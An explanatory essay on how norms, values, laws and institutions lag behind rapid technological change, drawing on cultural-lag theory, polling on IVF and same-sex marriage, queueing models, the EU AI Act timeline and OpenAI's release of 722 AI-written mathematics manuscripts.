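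Ogburn's explanation shows that the delay had little to do with thinking time. Only a minority of workers needed the law, while the legislatures that had to pass it represented everyone, including the employers who would pay. He listed other causes too, such as a shortage of new ideas about government, legislatures that met only every two years, and moral approval of the old ways. In the model, all of these would go into τ. Some would shrink if people were cleverer or better informed, but the conflict over who pays might not.

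Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* still teach cultural lag, but it has serious critics. Heather Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, argues that the hypothesis assumes that the parts of a culture fit together and that change is progress. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Saying that a law "lags" suggests that technology has set the right direction and the law should catch up.

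One of Ogburn's own examples, the Hopi of Arizona, shows the problem. They lived in villages on top of steep mesas, probably for defence. Raids had stopped about fifty years earlier, but women still carried water up several hundred feet every day. Ogburn thought the Hopi no longer had a reason to live on the mesas and could have saved themselves a lot of work by moving down. He considered the work of carrying water but gave little weight to what else the villages might mean to the people in them. Some Hopi families still live on the mesas a century later, which is hard to call a delay.

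Ogburn allowed for exceptions. He accepted that ideas sometimes change first, and that people could in principle prepare for a new technology before it arrived. He also admitted that whether a custom still fits is often a matter of opinion. In the demographic data, France is an exception where behaviour changed first. French couples began having fewer children before the long decline in deaths started.

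The argument about speed does not need to assume that technology should lead. It requires only that two things depend on each other and change at different rates. When they no longer fit together, people may change the law, restrict the technology, or accept the mismatch. If a company can screen embryos for intelligence before a country has decided whether to allow it, a ban might be a good adjustment. In this neutral sense, a lag is the time before people have worked out which of the two should change.

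The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Aceleración social*, a Spanish translation of an article on the ethics and politics of a high-speed society, puts less weight on technology's lead. His concern is that parts of society, such as politics and the economy, run at increasingly different speeds, a problem he calls *desynchronization*. Democracy is particularly vulnerable to this because people need time to form opinions, organise and bargain, and they need more of it when they disagree. Zantvoort explains in an essay on Rosa's work that modest change once let people believe they could plan their own lives and steer society. Rosa thinks politics has now fallen so far behind technology and the economy that it mostly reacts to them.

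Rosa goes further than Ogburn. In Ogburn's account the law eventually catches up, whereas Rosa suggests that a government that is always late may stop trying to steer. In terms of the two clocks, the institution would no longer be moving towards technology, so the gap would not close even if technology stopped advancing.

Rosa's claim is broad and hard to test. Legislatures can act fast in an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers sweeping emergency powers. But nearly everyone agreed that something had to happen at once, and few members can have studied the whole Act, so the case is little guide to whether a legislature could settle a disputed question, such as who should pay for much longer lives, nearly as quickly.

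### Wanting the end without wanting every route

A distinction made by the economist Amartya Sen can help explain why the route might matter even if the endorsed goal is good and people eventually reach it. A *culmination outcome* is the final result alone. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how that result came about, such as who chose it, what they did and whether the process was fair.

Sen's example is a garden party with one very comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted if the host leads her to it but refuse to run across the lawn and grab it, even though she would end up in the same chair either way. Her preferences are consistent, because she cares about behaving well as well as sitting comfortably. Someone who knew only that she liked the chair could not tell which way of getting it she would accept.

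Most people in the imaginary country would want fewer deaths from cancer and dementia, and most could probably accept a society where one person in ten is over 80. That doesn't mean they would accept every way of getting there. One government might raise the retirement age gradually after an election fought on the issue. Another might run out of money in year six and cut pensions overnight by decree. Both routes could lead to the same age structure and pension law, but a voter who wanted the cures could reasonably object to the overnight cut.

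The objection to the sudden cut combines two complaints. The first is that it would make some old people poor, which anyone adding up the good and bad effects over time would already count without drawing on Sen. The second is that nobody asked the people affected. This complaint would remain even if everyone could afford the cut, and a description of the final result leaves it out. Consultation is also what is most at risk when events move faster than elections.

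Sen's distinction is not a general reason to go slowly. The comprehensive outcome of a slow route includes everyone who dies while the country holds its consultations, which in the imaginary country would be 250,000 people a year. Those people would have had no more say in the timetable than the pensioners whose income was cut. The distinction means that a vote for the cure cannot settle the choice of route, which still has to be made on the merits of each.

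### Is a mixture of familiar parts familiar?

A good objection to this is that every society already mixes old and new. Britain has online banking and a hereditary monarch, and people in Lagos and Tokyo use smartphones while living under laws older than the telephone. If people understand the new medicine and the old pension law, they should be able to understand the two together.

People can often judge a mixture of old and new institutions by judging each part separately. This works when the parts don't affect each other. A person's view of online banking doesn't depend on how her country chooses its head of state, so having both raises no new question. A large number of possible mixtures therefore doesn't mean that many would be hard to judge. If ten institutions can each be old or new, there are 1,022 combinations besides all old and all new. Nobody has experience of most of them, but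 most would probably be unremarkable.

The objection fails when the parts interact, as they did in the demographic transition. Some people were familiar with having seven babies, and people elsewhere were familiar with nearly all babies surviving. When the two were combined, families reached a size that had been rare in either world. Skirbekk and colleagues estimate that before and during the transition, European women seldom had more than about three children who survived to the middle of their own child-bearing years. In Kuwait in the mid-1960s, the figure reached 6.8. A custom of dividing a farm equally among the children works tolerably well with two or three heirs. With seven, each may get too little land to live on, and the family would have to decide who leaves. Parents could not have worked out what was fair just from knowing about large families and good medicine.

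Even then, a mixture is new only until someone has been through it, because countries that start later can watch their neighbours. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that income alone poorly predicted when births would start to fall. Their model fit far better when it included the number of countries where births had already started to fall, although that number rises over time and so may reflect other worldwide trends. Births were more likely to start falling in a country when they had already done so in places close to it in both distance and language. Being close in only one of these ways made almost no detectable difference.

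Neighbours that share a language also tend to share newspapers, religions and trade, so this pattern does not prove that they copied each other. But it fits the idea that people learn from others whose lives they can see and understand. If they do, each country that makes a change makes it easier for the next, which would help explain why later falls in births were so much faster. This kind of learning requires some countries to go first. If a treatment for ageing reached fifty rich countries in the same two years, none of them could wait to see how the others got on.

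The objection is about half right for the imaginary country. Its finance ministry could look at Japan, which already has about the same share of old people, and its actuaries could estimate how much the extra pensions would cost for each additional year of life. That part of the problem is familiar. But the total cost depends on how many years the treatment adds, and Japan can't serve as a guide to that because its old people haven't had the treatment. Families would face the same uncertainty. A woman of 60 might be counting on her parents' house to pay for her retirement, without knowing whether she will inherit it at 65 or at 95.

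## How long norms and values take to settle

Families have customs about inheritance because many generations have inherited, usually in middle age, and have seen how it turned out, but there are no customs yet for inheriting at 95. If an actuary could tell the woman of 60 exactly when she would inherit the house, she could plan her retirement, but she might still not know whether parents who live to 120 ought to hand over some of their property sooner.

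*Settling time* is how long a norm, law or value takes to stabilize after conditions change. The two-clock model simplified it to a constant fifteen years. Real settling times run from a few weeks to more than a century, and AI could shorten some much more than others.

### One healthy baby

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is the usual example of fast acceptance. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reports that a month later, 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 53% said they would be willing to try it if they could not have a child.

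The real swing may have been smaller. The two polls asked different questions, and people can suspect that God disapproves of something and still favour allowing it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says the birth brought wonder and hope, and criticises some people for rewriting this history in the face of public opposition to cloning and "designer babies". If many Americans were already half willing to accept IVF and only needed to see that it worked, the swing is weak evidence that deep moral objections can disappear in a month.

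Kiefer notes in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that some of the objections in 1978 were ideological and others were about health. A healthy baby answered the most urgent question about health, but could not show whether children conceived this way would become healthy adults or have healthy children themselves. In 1999, 21 years after Louise's birth, her younger sister, Natalie Brown, became the first person conceived through IVF to have a child. Better analysis might have found problems in the medical records sooner, but researchers would still have had to wait for the children to grow up. Meanwhile, Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

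Some questions about a technology take much longer to settle than others. Most Americans accepted within a month that couples could use IVF, but more than 45 years later they still disagreed about the status of leftover embryos and what people owe them. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treatment, and within weeks the legislature passed a law to protect clinics from lawsuits.

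More experience with IVF would not settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what an embryo is, and healthy babies are not evidence for either view. To answer such questions, people need to argue about which familiar case a new one resembles and whether the resemblance matters. AI could do part of this within minutes, since it can collect objections, find precedents and explain both in plain language. People would still have to test the arguments on cases they care about and discuss them with people they trust, which takes much longer.

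### When a quarter of the group switches

People can decide for themselves whether to use IVF, but many norms work only if others follow them too. If most people retire at 65, employers plan for it, pension schemes are designed around it, and friends stop working at about the same age. Someone might think 75 would be fairer and still retire at 65. Such norms can last long after many people have privately stopped believing in them, and then change suddenly.

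Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to change an established norm in an experiment published in *Science* in 2018. They recruited online groups of 20 to 30 people and repeatedly paired them at random to name a face in a photograph. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon agreed on one. The researchers then added people who were told to always use a different name. Groups kept the old name unless these people made up about a quarter of the group or more, in which case most of the others switched.

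A group can also keep a norm that most of its members would be better off without. In a 2021 laboratory experiment, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler gradually changed what participants preferred, while penalising anyone who acted differently from the rest. Many groups kept the old behaviour after it had become bad for them. This happened even when members could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when the researchers helped everyone understand that they would all benefit.

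AI could shorten this kind of delay. A cheap, trustworthy survey might reveal that most workers would rather retire gradually, and the norm might then change within months. But Centola's participants were choosing a name for a face, which has no moral importance. They could switch without thinking that the old name had been wrong, and they would presumably have switched back if another quarter of the group had insisted. The experiments show how fast people can coordinate, but not how fast they can reach a judgment they would still hold after the next change of fashion.

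### Do adults change their minds?

A society's values can also change without anyone changing their mind, through *generational replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how much changes in values in the United States depend on this process. It tests 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to church attendance, using data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years.

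People often answer the same question differently two years apart, but that alone doesn't show they changed their minds. They may have misread the question or been in an unusual mood. The third interview helps separate these cases. If a woman really changed her mind between 2006 and 2008, her 2010 answer should usually match her 2008 one. If she has a stable view and wavers around it, her 2010 answer is as likely to match the first as the second.

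Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a survey question on whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had merely been wavering, about 129 would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

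Of the 183 measures, 108 showed some lasting change, while the other 75 fitted stable dispositions, with no evidence of lasting change. For most of those 108, less than 1% of people seemed to have changed lastingly, and the share was never more than 5%. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of change came from people aged 30 or under.

Longer studies find only a little more change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch used panels from five countries, some lasting decades. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 297 of his 428 questions fitted a model in which adults keep changing, but answers moved by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, it would take about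 140 years to move by one standard deviation, a typical difference between a person and the average. Edelmann and colleagues also analysed 609 questions themselves and found that, on average, changes during adulthood accounted for less than 10% of the lasting differences they measured. The rest already existed when the surveys began.

Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. Suppose equal numbers of people turn 18 each year and everyone dies at 80. New adults then replace about 1.6% of the adult population a year, or 16% in a decade. If 80% of new adults support something that only 27% of the dying supported, and nobody else changes their mind, support rises by about eight or nine points in that decade. If a technology went through a century of progress in the same ten years, about five sixths of the adults living with it by the end would already have been adults when that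 progress began.

Longer lives would slow this down further. If everyone lived to 150, then once the population had stabilised, new adults would replace less than 0.8% of it a year. People who had reached adulthood since a given date would take 66 years to become half of all adults, compared with 31 years now. So if AI helped people live longer, it would lengthen a settling time that it can otherwise do almost nothing to shorten. A treatment that kept brains young might also keep people more open to new ideas, but nobody knows whether older adults are set in their views because of ageing or because they have already made up their minds.

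This evidence comes from ordinary conditions and may be a poor guide to how people would respond to extraordinary ones. People may rarely revise their views on abortion, for example, because they have little reason to. Kiley and Vaisey's main measure also does not count shifts that move everyone's answers equally in the same direction, which a society-wide change might cause.

### Same-sex marriage

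Adults can change their views much faster, as they did on same-sex marriage. In 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages. By 2022 the figure was 71%, according to Gallup (2026), and in May 2026 it was 65%.

Gallup doesn't follow the same people over time, but its breakdown by age gives a rough idea of how many changed their minds. Everyone aged 55 or over in 2026 was at least 25 in 1996. In 2026, 52% of them supported same-sex marriage. If about 30% of the same people supported it in 1996, their support rose by 22 points, while support among all adults rose by 38. That would mean changed minds account for somewhat more than half of the rise, and generational replacement for most of the rest. But this group's support in 1996 may have been above 30%, because people who were already old then, most of whom have since died, were probably less favourable. If it was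 35%, changed minds would account for a little under half. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the General Social Survey and found that most of the change between 1988 and 2010 came from people revising their views.

Kiley and Vaisey's panels covered years when support for gay rights was rising fast, and answers to all six of their questions on the subject showed lasting change. Support for legal marijuana was growing too, but they found only weak evidence that individuals were changing their minds about it, and they attribute the shift mainly to generational replacement. Support for two positions can therefore rise at the same time for different reasons, and the reason affects how quickly opinion can shift, since persuasion can happen in a few years while generational replacement takes longer.

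They suggest that gay marriage was different because it was constantly in the news and political leaders were changing sides. Their results for other subjects suggest that public commitments help a change last. People who switched parties were more likely to stay switched than people who moved from liberal to conservative in their own minds. A new churchgoer makes friends at church, who give her a reason to keep going. Laws and marriages may have worked similarly, since it is harder to see gay marriage as an abstract danger again after attending a cousin's wedding.

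### Outside the conditions that formed them

IVF and same-sex marriage extended familiar institutions, parenthood and marriage, to more couples. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries about conditions much further from anything people know. Dai's December 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, starts with a weakness of machine-learning systems. These systems usually do well on new cases that resemble the examples they were trained on. When the new cases are different, which researchers call *distributional shift*, the systems may fail badly without signaling uncertainty. A system trained on pictures of roads in daylight may give a confident but wrong answer about a road covered in snow.

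Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of this weakness. They also formed under a limited range of conditions and may be unreliable outside it. An *aligned* AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want, could therefore cause harm by succeeding. People might gain new powers, or face unfamiliar circumstances, faster than their moral views could develop. Their values might then no longer apply, or might lead to nearly random judgments. While learning what people like most, the AI might also discover things that exploit a flaw in their motivation, such as a far more addictive video game. Dai adds that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but that AI would by default make them much worse, because it would speed up invention more than people's understanding of how to handle inventions safely.

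The comparison with machine learning gives a reason to look for this problem, but the post offers no evidence of how common it is. It should help that people, unlike an image classifier, can notice that a situation is strange, distrust their first reaction, and ask someone else or wait. A conflict between gut feeling and careful reasoning is also a warning. But this protection takes time, so it only works if a person can put off the decision. A pension minister whose fund runs out in year six, for example, has to act by then even if her intuitions still conflict with her reasoning.

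The comparison is also unclear about what it means for a value to be mistaken. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog, anyone can check the photograph. Moral judgments have no such check, but comparing them with people's settled judgments is a partial substitute. An early judgment was unreliable if the same people would reject it after experience, argument and time. By that test, the Americans who approved of IVF in August 1978 mostly did well. Their values worked in a new situation, probably because the result was something they understood, a couple with a baby. Dai's argument is stronger for inventions whose results are also unfamiliar.

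### Not knowing what will happen, and not knowing what it is worth

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related difficulty in individual lives. She argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Having a first child can do both. A woman deciding whether to become a mother can look up the cost, the loss of sleep and the average effect on happiness. But Paul argues that the woman can't know in advance what being the parent of this child will be like for her, so she can't put a value on it. If motherhood will change her priorities, she also has to decide whether to choose by her current priorities or her future ones.

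This separates two kinds of ignorance. The finance minister who doesn't know whether the new 80-year-olds will live to 90 or 120 lacks a fact. Once she has it, she can apply ordinary ideas about fair contributions, at least as a start. A couple who marry at 30 and expect to live to 150 could have perfect statistics on how many marriages of 120-year-olds last, and still might not know whether a promise for 120 years is admirable or foolish. More intelligence can often supply missing facts sooner, but it is less clear that it can supply the experience Paul thinks people need.

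Paul's argument doesn't cover every new situation. People can value many results without having experienced them, and nobody needs to have had Alzheimer's to want a way to prevent it. People can also ask others who have had the experience. Someone deciding whether to have children can easily find parents to ask, and their reports are often useful, though no substitute for being a parent. But in a fast transition there might be few people to ask, since almost everyone would reach the new condition together. The experience may also have changed the people who report on it. Most parents say they are glad they had children, but that may be partly because having children changed what they value.

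Philosophers of technology have made a similar argument about whole societies. Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues describe *technomoral change*, in which new technologies alter the moral standards people use to judge them. The contraceptive pill is a common example. People first judged it by existing views about sex and marriage, but it helped change those views by separating sex from pregnancy.

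Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel argued in 2022 that accounts of this kind leave out a stage between the old standard and the new one, when people may not know which applies. This moral uncertainty is much of what makes a technology disruptive. It also leads people to investigate which standard applies, and new standards develop through that investigation. Their three cases were the pill, early pregnancy tests and brain death.

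Brain death shows the difference between facts and values. By the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors could describe the patient's condition but could not determine from it whether the patient was dead. Until then, the heart, lungs and brain had always stopped within minutes of each other, so nobody had needed to decide which one defined death. A Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that permanent loss of brain function should count as death, and American legal bodies agreed on a model law in 1981. Japan did not allow doctors to take organs from brain-dead patients until 1997. The condition was medically the same in both countries, so missing facts explain little of the sixteen-year gap between these laws. Japanese distrust after a disputed heart transplant in 1968 explains much more.

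The same kind of question may arise about AI. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a family that has spent decades talking to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. The AI tells the family her stories and helps settle quarrels. The great-grandchildren might come to feel that they owe it something. They could know exactly how the software worked and still not know whether switching it off would be like cancelling a subscription or a second bereavement.

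Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies put together to solve practical problems, not as a hidden fact to discover. They expect AI to force societies to do a lot of this work in a short time. Maritime law, for instance, lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. A similar rule could apply to an AI that pays for its own servers and outlives its owner.

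If they are right, societies could settle some questions about AI quickly, because lawyers could adapt an existing rule without first agreeing on what AI is. But if a norm is a tool, there is also reason to expect delay, because people have to use it for a while to find out whether it works. Another of their examples is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a hundred years of struggle. The local Māori people already regarded the river as an ancestor. Much of that time went on getting the state to recognise their view, which faster reasoning alone would not have achieved.

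### Harmless doubt and shallow agreement

People often live with unsettled judgments. Americans have argued for decades about frozen embryos while couples have used IVF to have children. Many survey answers vary so much from one interview to the next that the people giving them probably have no firm view, yet the country still functions. On most questions an ordinary person never has to decide anything, and on many others she can decide for herself and let her neighbour do otherwise. Doubt becomes a problem when people have to make a shared decision by a deadline, or one that they can't reverse. The couple married for 120 years can divorce, but a country that had edited the genes of a whole generation of children would find it much harder to undo its decision.

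A settled judgment can also be worse than an unsettled one. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults still supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the survey dropped the question because so few people supported such a law. The slow change harmed interracial couples, who would have gained if their neighbours had changed their minds in a month. They did not have to wait for everyone to agree before they could marry, because the Supreme Court had struck down such laws in 1967. A long settling time gives people more chances to correct a mistake, but it also leaves mistakes in place for longer.

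The opposite worry is that people may agree quickly without much thought. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage could be a sign of this. Each Gallup poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the fall from 71% to 65% might be partly chance. But the yearly figures have drifted down since 2023, and the change among Republicans is far larger. Gallup found 55% of Republicans in favour in 2021 and 2022, while *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports 37% in May 2026. Generational replacement is much too slow to explain this. Either many Republicans changed their minds again, or supporters left the party and opponents joined it.

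If people had adopted their view because party leaders did, they might drop it when the leaders changed course. That fits Kiley and Vaisey's explanation of why views on gay rights moved so fast. The explanation doesn't fit everyone, since support among Democrats and independents has stayed largely stable and total support is still more than twice what it was in 1996. Gallup expects support to grow again in the coming decades if young adults keep their present views. The rapid change seems to have been real for most Americans, though it may have been shallow for a minority. The difference matters to the more than 800,000 same-sex couples who have married. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux found that lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced legislation calling for a ban, although most of it made little progress.

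A single poll can't distinguish shallow agreement from a settled judgment, because both produce the same percentage. Interviewing the same people at least three times would help, particularly if the interviews continued after party leaders or the news had turned the other way. A settled view should survive that turn and a change in how the interviewer introduces the subject, and people should be able to apply it to a case they haven't heard before. In Gallup polls that asked about same-sex marriage without first raising gay rights, support was 28% in March 2005 and 39% about six weeks later. Small samples may explain some of that jump, but we should expect such instability when many people are still making up their minds.

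Researchers would need to study decisions as well as opinions to find out whether unsettled judgment does harm. They could compare places that had to decide early with places that could wait, looking at how often each later reversed its decisions and how much harm the reversals did. If the early deciders did no worse, doubt about values would be a weak reason to slow anything down. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for a large set of technologies. IVF and brain death are useful cases, but philosophers and journalists picked them because they make good stories, so they aren't evidence of how often things go wrong.

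In the imaginary country, people would probably accept the new treatment about as quickly as Americans accepted IVF, since its first effect would be to keep their parents alive. Their views on what the generations owe one another could take much longer to settle. Kiley and Vaisey found that older adults changed their minds more than younger ones on a few questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. They suggest that people may not form a clear view on such questions until they have to. If a government asked voters in year two how families should share the care of 100-year-olds, many might not have a clear view, because most would not yet have a 100-year-old to care for.

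## When questions reach institutions faster than they can be answered

In year two, the imaginary country's government would have to decide whether insurers may charge treated people less, whether judges appointed for life should still serve for life, and how often drivers over 90 need an eye test, as well as how to care for 100-year-olds. A competent committee could deal with any one of these questions in about a month, but it could not deal with fifty in the same month.

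### An institution as a queue

Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, gives a simple way to think about this. Suppose questions arrive at random times and one committee takes them in order. Some questions take longer than others, also at random, and the committee could answer μ of them a year if it never had to wait for work. If λ questions arrive each year and λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a question's arrival to its answer is

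1/(μ − λ) years.

With capacity for 12 questions a year, the results are as follows.

| Questions arriving each year | Mean time to an answer | Mean number unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 1 |
| 9 | 4 months | 3 |
| 11 | 1 year | 11 |
| 60 | no limit | grows by 48 a year |

When the committee goes from 6 questions a year to 11, its work less than doubles, but answers take six times as long. The committee cannot use quiet weeks to work on questions that have not yet arrived. It can only use them to catch up after busy spells, and it has plenty of quiet weeks at 6 questions a year but very few at 11. An institution can therefore cope well for decades and still be close to its limit.

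When 60 questions arrive each year, the committee never catches up, and its *backlog* of unanswered questions grows to about 480 in ten years, or forty years' work. If arrivals then fell back to 6 a year, the committee would have only half its time for old questions and would need another eighty years to clear them. But if the committee had also become ten times faster, a question would take about six days, so the trouble again comes from unequal acceleration.

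Real institutions have options that this model omits, most obviously adding staff. Ten such committees could answer 120 questions a year, enough to keep up with 60, but each question would still take about a month. A question that required a two-year trial would take at least two years, however many committees there were.

An institution can also take urgent questions first. If 6 of the 60 are urgent and the committee drops everything else for them, those 6 still take two months on average, but the other 54 pile up. That may be fine if most of the 54 concern eye tests, but it would be bad if they included pensions.

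The best solution is often a rule that settles many cases together, such as one decision about medical fitness that covers drivers, pilots and surgeons. But answers can raise new questions. If each answer raises half a new question on average, 6 original questions a year become 12 in total, and the committee has no spare capacity left. A committee under pressure can also clear its list by answering badly, which would look like a success in the table.

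### Four ways a law can fail

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the legal version of this trouble the *pacing problem*. In a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, he gave two reasons for it. Legislators often write laws as if technology will stay as it is, and the institutions that could update those laws have become slower. In the queue, the second reason matters as much as the first. If a committee's capacity falls from 12 questions a year to 8 while arrivals rise only from 6 to 7, the mean time to an answer increases from two months to a year.

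Most inventions don't need their own laws, though the pacing problem can make it sound as if they do. Existing fraud laws, for example, already cover fraud committed by email. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes four ways new technology can cause problems for law, and all four could arise in the imaginary country.

A new technology may need a special rule, perhaps on whether employers can require staff to take the treatment. Existing law may be uncertain, as when a will leaves a house to whoever looks after its owner "in old age" and the owner is a healthy 95. A rule may cover too much or too little. A yearly medical test for every driver over 80 made sense when many had failing eyesight or early dementia, but it would waste the time of millions of healthy people. And a rule may become obsolete, as a grant for families caring for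 a parent with dementia would if dementia nearly disappeared.

These failures put different demands on institutions. A court can settle an uncertain phrase for everyone in a single case, although somebody has to bring the case and pay for it. An obsolete grant can remain in law for years without hurting anyone. A rule that covers too much may need a new statute, which has to compete with every other bill for the legislature's time. The number of outdated laws is therefore a poor measure of the backlog that matters.

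### The EU's AI Act, 2021 to 2028

Technology overtook the European Union's AI Act while legislators were still writing it. The draft that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single intended use. In Bennett Moses's terms, the draft now covered too little, and legislators had to agree on rules for general-purpose models as well as the rest of the Act.

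They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, the centre of the original proposal, were to follow in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices.

By late 2025 the technical standards that would help companies comply were behind schedule, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission proposed a delay that November. The amending law took effect in July 2026, days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. So the main duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. If technology moved ten times faster than usual, that period would contain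 about 66 years of change at the usual pace.

The standards bodies' backlog explains only part of the delay. Much of it came from the number of stages a single question had to pass through. Companies also lobbied for the postponement, and more staff at the standards bodies would not have changed their interests. Europeans still had some protection in the meantime, because data protection and discrimination law already applied to software that rejected job applicants. A late duty with standards may also be better for companies than one that takes effect on time but that nobody knows how to meet.

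In education, the technology may change before questions about it can be usefully answered. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, 2026) describes the usual way of reforming university science teaching, in which researchers design a method, test it, and then persuade other departments to adopt it. Generative AI reversed this order, because students were using it before anyone had much evidence on how it affected learning. The paper calls it an *arrival technology*, a term borrowed from Reich and Dukes.

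Calculators also came from outside education, but the basic handheld, scientific, graphing and web-based kinds arrived in turn, roughly ten years apart, so teachers had time to adjust to each. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein think an AI tool may be obsolete within a semester. A well-designed two-year trial of it could then reach the right conclusion and still be useless to next year's students. They recommend organising reform around ways of teaching instead of particular tools, and having staff and students investigate together while the evidence is still forming. Like a rule that settles many cases, a good principle about when students should work unaided could outlast several models, though somebody would still have to find out whether it was good.

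### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematics is a simpler test than law or teaching, because its basic question is usually whether a proof is correct. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems fully and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). One manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' best-known prize (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

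Few mathematicians would object to having these problems solved, but the number of solutions was hard to handle. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts, however, typically take months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

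A computer had already checked some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a proof consists of steps small enough for software to verify each one. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while the figure in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* is about a third. The other results had no such guarantee, and OpenAI warned that some of them might contain errors.

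Even when a proof is written in Lean, a person has to check that it proves what the paper claims. Suppose a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean version covers only even numbers up to a million. The software would accept a correct proof of the second statement, which mathematicians have long known to be true, but the paper's claim would still be unproved. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the paper's.

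That comparison can be much quicker than reading the proof. The manuscript on the weaker Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but its main statement takes nine lines of Lean and uses a standard definition. An expert who trusts the software can concentrate on those nine lines. Lean works a bit like the general rule in the queue, because it replaces hundreds of separate checks with one piece of software that people can test thoroughly.

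Human checks covered much less. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven of them significant, and only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports it had not endorsed them. Nobody seems to have published how many manuscripts an outside expert has read in full.

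Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The seventeen manuscripts are just over 2% of the total, which is not alarming, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. But the real error rate could be well above 2%, because this figure counts only problems found almost immediately.

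The sign error was in one manuscript, and the other two failed because they used its construction. Other results in the release depend on each other in the same way. A proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results, so a reviewer may have to check three papers instead of one. Nobody had confirmed either of those two results by 10 October. If each of the three were 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, the final conclusion would be about 73% likely to be right.

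Poor writing adds to the work. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited earlier work better than before. In the Information Age essay *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

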